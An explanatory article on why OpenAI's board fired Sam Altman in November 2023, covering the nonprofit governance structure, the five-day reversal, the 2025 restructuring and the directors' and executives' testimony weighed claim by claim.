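# Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023: the stated reasons and the governance structure

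## The nonprofit board, its power over the chief executive, and the statement of 17 November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it, OpenAI, Inc., fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The directors gave no examples when they fired him, and people have argued about their reasons ever since. Former directors have given their account, a law firm has reviewed the episode, and several of the people involved testified in 2025 and 2026 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI.

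Four board members removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without consulting its investors, and they had the legal right to do so.

### A charity in charge of a company

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its certificate of incorporation and bylaws are in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator. Under the certificate, OpenAI had no stock, its property was irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes, and it did not exist for anyone's private gain. Altman saw the lack of owners as an advantage. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law-journal study of AI start-ups, quotes him telling an interviewer in December 2015, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders."

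By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. That March OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes, but returns were capped at a fixed multiple of the money invested. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds.

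A hundredfold cap on returns only matters after an extraordinary success, so until then the rules on control were the more important limit on investors. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

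By 2023, the board governed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled the capped-profit company through a wholly owned management company, OpenAI GP LLC. A holding company for employees and investors owned most of the capped-profit company, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no seat on the board. It had started with $1 billion in 2019 and later committed billions more, much of it as cloud computing. Its licences did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technology OpenAI most wanted to build. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and the board would decide when the company had reached it.

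In an ordinary start-up, as Fan and Nguyen describe it, venture investors take board seats along with their shares and often hold most of the votes, so they can replace directors who do something foolish. OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders. Confino (2023), a reporter for Fortune, made this point during the crisis by quoting the Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, but humanity has no way to vote directors out. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are the main outside check, and they work far too slowly to settle a dispute over a chief executive in a weekend.

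### Four votes out of six

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Two of them were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was the only one of the four who worked there. Adam D'Angelo, who joined the board in 2018, ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been chief technology officer of Facebook. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and former head of the city-modelling firm GeoSim, also joined in 2018. Helen Toner, who joined in September 2021, was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research institute.

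OpenAI called D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner independent directors, meaning that they did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it. Fan and Nguyen doubt that the three were independent in any wider sense. D'Angelo's company, Quora, was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that Fan and Nguyen treat as a competitor of OpenAI, though D'Angelo has described it as more of a collaborator. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose followers often give great weight to the long-term dangers of AI. Fan and Nguyen infer from these affiliations that outside commitments may have swayed the board, but an affiliation is weak evidence of why someone cast a particular vote.

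Under the bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016, the board could remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. The directors therefore did not need to prove anything against Altman, or even give a reason for dismissing him, although he might have had claims under an employment contract. Altman also sat on the board. Shareholders normally decide who sits on a company's board, but at OpenAI that power belonged to the corporation's "members", who were the directors themselves. A majority of them could remove any director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice.

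This helps to explain how the four kept their plan from Altman and Brockman. To dismiss the chief executive at a special meeting, they would have had to give every director at least 48 hours' notice, and to do it without a meeting they would have needed the whole board's written consent. But the four could first sign to remove Altman and Brockman as directors, and then, as the whole remaining board, dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. This reconstruction relies on the 2016 bylaws, which may have changed by 2023. They limited the board to seven, for instance, but OpenAI listed eight directors in 2019, so the members had presumably amended them by then.

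A year earlier, four signatures would not have been enough. OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 lists nine directors, so a majority was five. Three of them left in 2023. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, resigned in March to avoid conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, left that spring, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July to run for president. The departures of Hoffman and Zilis reduced the board to seven and the majority to four. The majority was still four after Hurd's departure left six directors.

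The four directors who dismissed Altman would have needed the support of Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd on the board of nine. On the board of six, four votes were the minimum for a majority. The three independent directors could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever, so his motives matter more than any other director's.

### "Not consistently candid"

OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement under the heading of a "leadership transition". It states that Altman "will depart as CEO" and does not use the word "fired". The board made its accusation in one sentence, writing that after a "deliberative review process" it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. The directors added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI.

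Taken literally, the statement is a complaint about what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them, since a lack of candour covers silence as well as falsehood. The directors did not accuse him of a crime, of misusing money or of deceiving customers. "Not consistently" suggests a pattern rather than one decisive lie. The mention of the board's responsibilities ties the complaint to the governance structure. Three of the four directors were outsiders with other jobs. They had no shareholders monitoring the company alongside them, and the bylaws expressly protected directors who relied in good faith on what officers told them. If the chief executive's account was unreliable, a board like this had few other ways of knowing what went on in the company.

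In its announcement, the board did not say when or about what Altman had been less than candid, and it gave no examples. The former directors provided those details only later. The board also did not disclose who had carried out the review, how long it had taken or how the vote had gone. OpenAI declined to answer questions about what the charge referred to, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). The board's description of the review as "deliberative" seems generous in hindsight, because the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had acted on an abridged timetable and without a full inquiry, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary.

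Much of the statement concerns OpenAI's mission. The directors wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission", and they ended with the founding of 2015, the restructuring of 2019 and their own duty to preserve the principles of the Charter. They did not claim that Altman had acted against the mission or that any product was unsafe. They said they dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, and cited the mission as the source of their authority to do so. Readers could easily confuse the two and conclude that the board had dismissed Altman over safety, and early press reports encouraged that reading. Fortune (2023), for example, relayed a New York Times report that Sutskever had worried about Altman bringing technology to market too quickly.

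In the closing paragraph, the directors wrote that "the majority of the board is independent." This had only just become true, because three of the four remaining directors were independent, compared with three of six that morning.

### Five days

Sutskever told Altman of the decision at noon on Friday, in a video meeting with every director except Brockman. Shortly afterwards, Brockman heard in a separate call that he had lost his board seat. The board had just announced that he would stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. By Saturday investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return, and the board was discussing it. The talks failed on Sunday, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming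 site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. The same day OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The count of signatures rose during the day from nearly 670 to about 745, out of 770 employees. Sutskever, who had by then publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal, also signed.

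Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to staff, where they also announced an independent review of the events and a non-voting observer seat on the board for Microsoft.

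Nothing in the 2016 bylaws obliged the directors to give way. Investors and employees had no vote, and only the members could elect Taylor and Summers. But the directors could not make employees stay. If nearly all of them had moved to Microsoft, the board would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff. Fan and Nguyen conclude that investors and employees forced the reinstatement and left the board unable to act independently. They are plainly right about the outcome, though the board did not concede everything, since Altman came back without a board seat and a review of the affair was to follow.

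### What replaced the structure

The arrangement lasted less than two more years. In October 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion on condition that OpenAI change its structure within two years. That December OpenAI argued that investors needed conventional equity at this scale, and that the existing structure did not allow the board to consider investors' interests directly. Under its first plan, the new company would have run its own affairs, while the nonprofit kept shares and pursued charitable work. After nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced a version on 28 October 2025 that kept the nonprofit in control.

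The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The capped-profit company has become OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' returns. The caps are gone, and all shareholders own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the holdings at the closing of the deal were:

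| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Fortune (2026) gave the same figures for the Foundation and Microsoft in February 2026, but any shares issued since the closing will have diluted both stakes. The magazine also confused ownership with control when it wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control". The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, and it would keep that power if its stake fell below 26 per cent.

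The directors' duty has changed more than their power. In 2023 they had to put the mission before the investors in every decision, but the mission now has that priority only in part of the business. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. On everything else, the directors may balance the mission against the shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes this arrangement as a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charity's purpose. Musk, who had left the board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman in his lawsuit of stealing the charity. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, according to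 KTVU's *Live updates*.

Since October 2025, dismissing the chief executive has also reportedly required the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The best available account, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), is a second-hand newsletter report of an expert witness's analysis in the Musk trial. Whether the new rule protects Altman depends on who sits on the board, because it also excludes employees from the vote. In November 2023 it would have required the votes of two of the three independent directors, and Sutskever's vote would not have counted.

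## The former directors' case: withheld and false information

Helen Toner gave the first long public account of the board's reasons in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied to them outright. She also rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Hetzner (2024), who covered the interview for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, asked OpenAI for comment and got no reply.

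Toner said Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any one incident, but after years of this all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In sworn video testimony that jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw in May 2026, she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

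This argument is reasonable. A director should probably accept a plausible excuse the first time but has grounds for doubt by the fifth, especially on a board made up largely of outsiders. However, the incidents strengthen the case only if each of them happened and the evidence comes from different sources, because five complaints from one informant are not much stronger evidence than one.

The technology journalist Alex Heath published extracts from the depositions in January 2026. In one of them, which appears in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer put six incidents to Tasha McCauley, and she agreed that each had counted against Altman:

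- He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release.
- He said that OpenAI's safety reviewers had approved all of three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone out in India without a safety review.
- He said, wrongly, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review.
- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He claimed, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

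The questions were leading, and most of McCauley's answers were little more than a yes, so the list is better evidence of what mattered to her than of what Altman did. Half of it concerns safety reviews. It doesn't include the Startup Fund, one of Toner's main examples on the podcast.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says the directors had no notice and learned of it on Twitter, where she saw screenshots. She was not surprised. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she testified, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She concluded that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company.

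Altman does not deny that the board had no notice of ChatGPT's release, but he disputes its importance. In an interview the day after Toner's podcast came out, he said that OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release. He also said that GPT-3.5, the model underneath it, had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a good deal with the board about a broader release plan. A betting pool among some employees supports his account of low expectations. The highest guess for how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week was 100,000. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that checks her claims one by one, accepts that the board had no notice but does not find this clearly serious, since nobody had shown that Altman broke a rule the board had set.

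Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time, later testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a release on that scale without any communication to the directors, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. If she is right, Altman knew afterwards that the directors expected to hear about releases, which makes any later silence harder to excuse, though her testimony does not establish that a rule existed beforehand. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk and works for his company Neuralink. Local News Matters (2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly confronted her with differences between her deposition and her answers in court.

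### The Startup Fund

According to Toner's deposition, the directors learned by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. At a dinner, founders and investors asked Adam D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board and perhaps some executives to find out, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies.

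Toner worried that OpenAI was contributing money and engineering time to the fund's companies while its investors might see none of the benefit. She also thought Altman should have told the other directors about the fund, because he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

OpenAI replied in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because, given the company's structure, this was the easiest way to start quickly. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. At trial Altman gave a more specific reason, which Lopatto and Field (2026) recorded in a later part of The Verge's live blog. He said he had temporarily served as general partner, the role that controls a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without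 OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have had tax problems. He also said he never received any money from the fund.

These replies address whether Altman profited, but Toner's complaint was that he did not tell the board. If he earned nothing, though, the omission looks more like carelessness than concealment. Toner's further claim, that Altman was "constantly" presenting himself as a director with no financial interest, is weaker. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* found no public statement of that kind. The closest was his remark to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. He may have gone further in private, but the only evidence of that is Toner's recollection.

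### Safety reviews

Toner said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details. Those that emerged in the lawsuit concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), an internal body that OpenAI and Microsoft created to review potentially risky models before release.

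In India, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the model did not present a huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful. Microsoft made the decision to deploy, and the directors complain that Altman did not tell them about it. Their complaint is fair if he knew in time, but McCauley's one-word answer does not establish whether he did.

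The most specific charge of lying concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

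Murati took part in the conversation and gave her answer under oath. But she described a statement Altman made to her, whereas in November 2023 the directors complained about his communications with the board. McCauley testified that she knew of that statement from screenshots. Local News Matters reports that Altman also told the board that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review, but only in a single line of a summary of Toner's testimony.

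It is also unclear whether the model skipped the review. Toner testified that it did, while Ilya Sutskever, who wrote about the matter in his memo to the directors, said he did not know. Murati's charge does not depend on the answer, because it concerns an alleged false statement about the lawyers' advice, not what happened to the model afterwards. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, went further and told the jury that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that he was assuming Musk's side would prove the facts.

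At trial, Altman responded in general terms. He disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings with the board.

### Complaints from executives

Murati complained more broadly about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he set executives against one another, undermined her in her job and at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

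Murati had put some of this in writing more than a year before Altman was fired. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman. In it she complained of constant panic and shifting priorities, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she did not hear them from other people. She also wrote that he contradicted himself by telling her that a team was failing or moving too slowly while also saying that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong.

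Murati wrote this more than a year before the dismissal, so she could not have made up the complaints afterwards to justify it. But the passages Field quotes describe Altman as a chaotic manager and do not accuse him of lying. Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

Murati also wanted Altman to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and showed no interest in telling her staff that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Because Murati did not want Altman gone, she had less reason to exaggerate his faults. But she evidently did not regard her complaints, the most detailed of any executive's, as grounds for dismissal.

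McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people at the company copied his dishonesty. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman about this on the stand, Altman replied that he had not heard her testimony, according to Futurism.

### The Sutskever memo

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. In Toner's account, the move against Altman began when Sutskever brought those concerns to her. He then discussed them with all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he explained how he had put it together.

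On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought dismissing Altman was the appropriate action. He sent the memo to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Altman did not get a copy. Sutskever believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Greg Brockman.

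Most of the screenshots, and possibly all of them, came from Murati. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, Sutskever conceded that he had done little to check what she told him:

- He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
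- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. That also came from Murati, and he did not ask Brockman about it.
- One section of the memo concerned the legal department and GPT-4 Turbo. He did not speak to Kwon, and he realised later that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed sending the model to the DSB.

When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not gone to Brockman, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he fully believed Murati. He did not mention secrecy, which would have been an understandable reason not to ask around, since any of these people might have alerted Altman. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now saw second-hand reports as an invitation to investigate further. He also denied that any fact he had learned since had changed his view.

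This damages the memo more than the directors' case. The directors had spoken to Murati themselves, and she has now testified first-hand about the legal department, so that charge no longer depends on Sutskever. The stories about Y Combinator and Stripe have no such support. There is also less corroboration than you would expect from the number of accusers, because Sutskever's and McCauley's accounts of what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo largely repeat Murati's evidence. According to Field, the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment on 16 November.

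### What the directors saw for themselves

Toner's deposition also covers conduct that the directors knew about independently of Murati. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. Toner said the directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models. D'Angelo's chatbot platform, Poe, ran on other firms' models instead. Brockman then gave a different reason for him to leave, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

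Toner persuaded Altman to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She later learned that he had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. They may have been, but D'Angelo did have a conflict worth discussing, because Poe sold access to Anthropic's models.

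The directors also could not agree on new board members. They considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Toner agreed with the lawyer that Altman had stalled and had contributed significantly to the deadlock. She also testified that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former director, while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

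Much of this supports the complaint about oversight better than the complaint about candour. Altman raised the Hurd donation openly. Zilis said a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company, gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Altman and Brockman both had money in Helion, but they disclosed this to the board and did not vote on the deal.

### How firm the evidence is

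Altman's side accepts that the board had no notice about ChatGPT and that he owned the fund, but neither fact involves a false statement. The allegations that he made false statements rest mostly on testimony.

| Claim | Basis | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT | Altman accepts it; Toner and Zilis testified to it | Whether he should have told the directors |
| Altman owned the Startup Fund without telling the board | OpenAI confirms the ownership; Toner testified to the silence | Whether the omission was deliberate |
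| Altman gave executives conflicting messages | Murati's document of September 2022 and her testimony | Whether this was dishonesty or poor management |
| He misreported the legal department's view on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's testimony, and screenshots that she supplied | Altman denies being dishonest; whether the model skipped review |
| He did not tell the board about the release in India | McCauley's testimony | Whether he knew in time |
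| He overstated the approvals for three GPT-4 enhancements | McCauley's yes to a lawyer's question | What he said, and which ones had approval |
| He did not raise the agreed problem with D'Angelo | Toner's word | What Altman and D'Angelo said to each other |
| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar conduct | Murati's word, passing on what Lightcap told her | Whether it is true |

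## The dispute over Helen Toner's paper "Decoding Intentions"

One of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed in her deposition was Altman's alleged false claim that she wanted Toner off the board. It arose from a paper, *Decoding Intentions*, that Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner published in October 2023 through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown institute where Toner worked. A short passage compares OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. Altman objected, and he and Sutskever discussed whether Toner should leave the board.

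### Costly signals

Most of "Decoding Intentions" is about how policymakers can make their own intentions on AI believable and judge the intentions of others, not about OpenAI. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner write that a government that misreads a rival may escalate a dispute by accident. Private companies complicate the problem, because they lead much of the research and their interests may differ from those of their home country.

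The authors' answer is the costly signal. CSET's executive summary defines it as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down or fail to deliver. From earlier scholarship the authors take four kinds:

| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Makes a public commitment that is embarrassing to break | A public promise to test and evaluate AI models |
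| Sunk costs | Accepts a cost that is built in from the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Takes on a cost that falls in the future | Accounting for how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Pays up front, but may recover some of the money later | Investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The general definition fits tying hands best, because the sender faces a penalty only for breaking a promise. A testing facility costs the same whether or not its owner keeps its word, so it is evidence of good intentions only if an insincere company would have been unwilling to build it. Reducible costs are even harder to judge, because a company that expects interpretable models to pay for themselves reveals little about its motives by investing in them.

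*Decoding Intentions* applies these ideas to three cases: military AI, the US government's promotion of AI that respects democratic rights, and private companies' release of large language models. It is fairly cautious about what signals can do, and warns, for example, that American statements about democratic AI could invite charges of hypocrisy and alienate partners who do not share those principles. It advises policymakers to practise sending and reading signals in simulated crises. CSET's one-page *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists six lessons. Neither that summary nor the paper's executive summary names OpenAI or Anthropic.

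### The passage on OpenAI and Anthropic

The third case study uses the two companies as examples of AI developers that went beyond public statements to show they were responsible. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the card as a sign of care but thought the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They wrote that the ChatGPT release appeared to have spurred "frantic corner-cutting".

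Anthropic, by contrast, had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. "Decoding Intentions" classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. The paper argued that Anthropic wanted to encourage better habits across the industry rather than recoup the money through a larger market share.

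Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave much the same explanation. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he says he held back an early Claude in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race, and calls the decision "very commercially expensive". He has an obvious interest in that account. The example also has a weakness as a signal, because outsiders could learn nothing from the delay until they knew Claude existed, and a company can later present almost any delay as restraint.

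The comparison takes up very little of the paper. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023) during the crisis, called it an "inoffensive page in a paper no one read". "Decoding Intentions" does not tell OpenAI to follow Anthropic's example, and it was written for policymakers rather than customers or investors. Still, OpenAI's executives were unlikely to read the page as neutral theory, because one of their own directors had co-written a paper that criticized the company's most successful product and praised a competitor.

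### Altman's complaint

After the paper came out, Altman confronted Toner and said she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Altman had a reasonable complaint. Readers give more weight to criticism of a company when it comes from one of its directors. Toner could have raised her worries about ChatGPT in a board meeting or left that case study to her co-authors. A director of an ordinary company would expect trouble if she publicly praised a competitor's judgement over her own company's.

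But OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, owed their first duty to its mission. A release that pushed rivals to cut corners on safety was a problem for that mission even if it was good for the business. OpenAI had also chosen a policy researcher as a director, so it should have expected her to publish research on AI policy. And Toner was criticising the effects of a release that, as Altman accepts, the board had not heard about in advance. She was not obliged to criticise it publicly, but these circumstances make her decision easier to understand.

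Sutskever sided with Altman on this point, although he later voted with Toner. In his 2025 deposition, he said he could not recall what the paper had criticised, only that it praised Anthropic. He called it a strange thing for her to write. Asked whether it was appropriate for an OpenAI board member, he replied that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her possible departure with at least Altman, and "at least at one point" he had expressed support for her leaving.

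The paper also appeared at an awkward time for people with ties to effective altruism. In November 2023 a jury convicted the movement's best-known supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside OpenAI had begun to worry about the movement's influence, and that some of the concern centred on Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker closely linked to the movement.

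OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pursued these connections when she questioned Sutskever. She established that Holden Karnofsky, whom Sutskever believed to have been associated with Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, and that Daniela and her brother Dario were both at Anthropic. Eddy seems to have been implying that Toner favoured a company run by people in her own circle. The suspicion is easier to understand given that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic after they fired Altman. But the family connections of Toner's former employer are poor evidence of why she wrote a page of a paper that had two other authors.

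### What Altman allegedly said about McCauley

Altman was free to argue for Toner's removal from the board, but the directors allege that he misrepresented another director's views to try to achieve it.

In December 2023 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Altman had called other board members and told them McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Wall Street Journal published a milder account the same month, in which directors compared their separate conversations with Altman and concluded that in one of them he had "left a misleading perception" that another director thought Toner should leave.

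Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey named the people involved in 2025. In *OpenAI #12*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises her account as saying that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had not said that.

McCauley's opinion mattered because removing a director took four of the six votes. If Brockman and Sutskever had both sided with Altman, they would have needed one more vote, from either McCauley or D'Angelo. A director in Sutskever's position who believed that McCauley was in favour would therefore have expected Toner to be removed. It's not clear whether Sutskever expressed his support for removing her before or after the alleged conversation. If it was after, Altman may have won that support with a false statement.

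Gwern argued that removing Toner would also have given Altman a temporary majority. Altman could have used it to appoint her replacement and then more directors who agreed with him, breaking the deadlock over new board members in his favour. But this argument depends on Sutskever staying loyal to Altman, and Sutskever had by then been weighing his concerns about Altman for months.

The testimony released in 2026 strengthens the charge by adding a second named source. When *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* judged the evidence "far from decisive" in 2024, Toner was the only person who had made the charge under her own name. McCauley has now supported it under oath, agreeing in Heath's extracts that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner "should obviously leave the board". Lopatto and Field recorded that jurors heard the same story in May 2026: Altman told Sutskever that another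 director had suggested Toner resign, and that director denied it.

McCauley is the best witness to what she herself said, but she did not hear what Altman told Sutskever. Sutskever's testimony matters more on that point, and when Eddy asked him about his conversation with Altman about Toner's possible departure, he said he did not remember the specifics. The essay found no document that supported the charge, and neither McCauley's answer nor the trial blog mentions one. So there is good evidence that McCauley never called for Toner's removal, but weaker evidence of exactly what Altman claimed she had said.

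Altman has answered only in general terms. The day after Toner's podcast appeared in May 2024, he said, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." At the trial, he attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

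Altman does not say in any of these answers what he told Sutskever about McCauley. In the last, he denies intent, which leaves room for an honest mistake. He might have read too much into something McCauley said, or Sutskever might have mistaken Altman's guess about her opinion for a report of it. Either would fit the Wall Street Journal's phrase about a misleading perception. If Altman did attribute the word "obviously" to McCauley, both explanations fit less well, because the word sounds like a report of something she had said.

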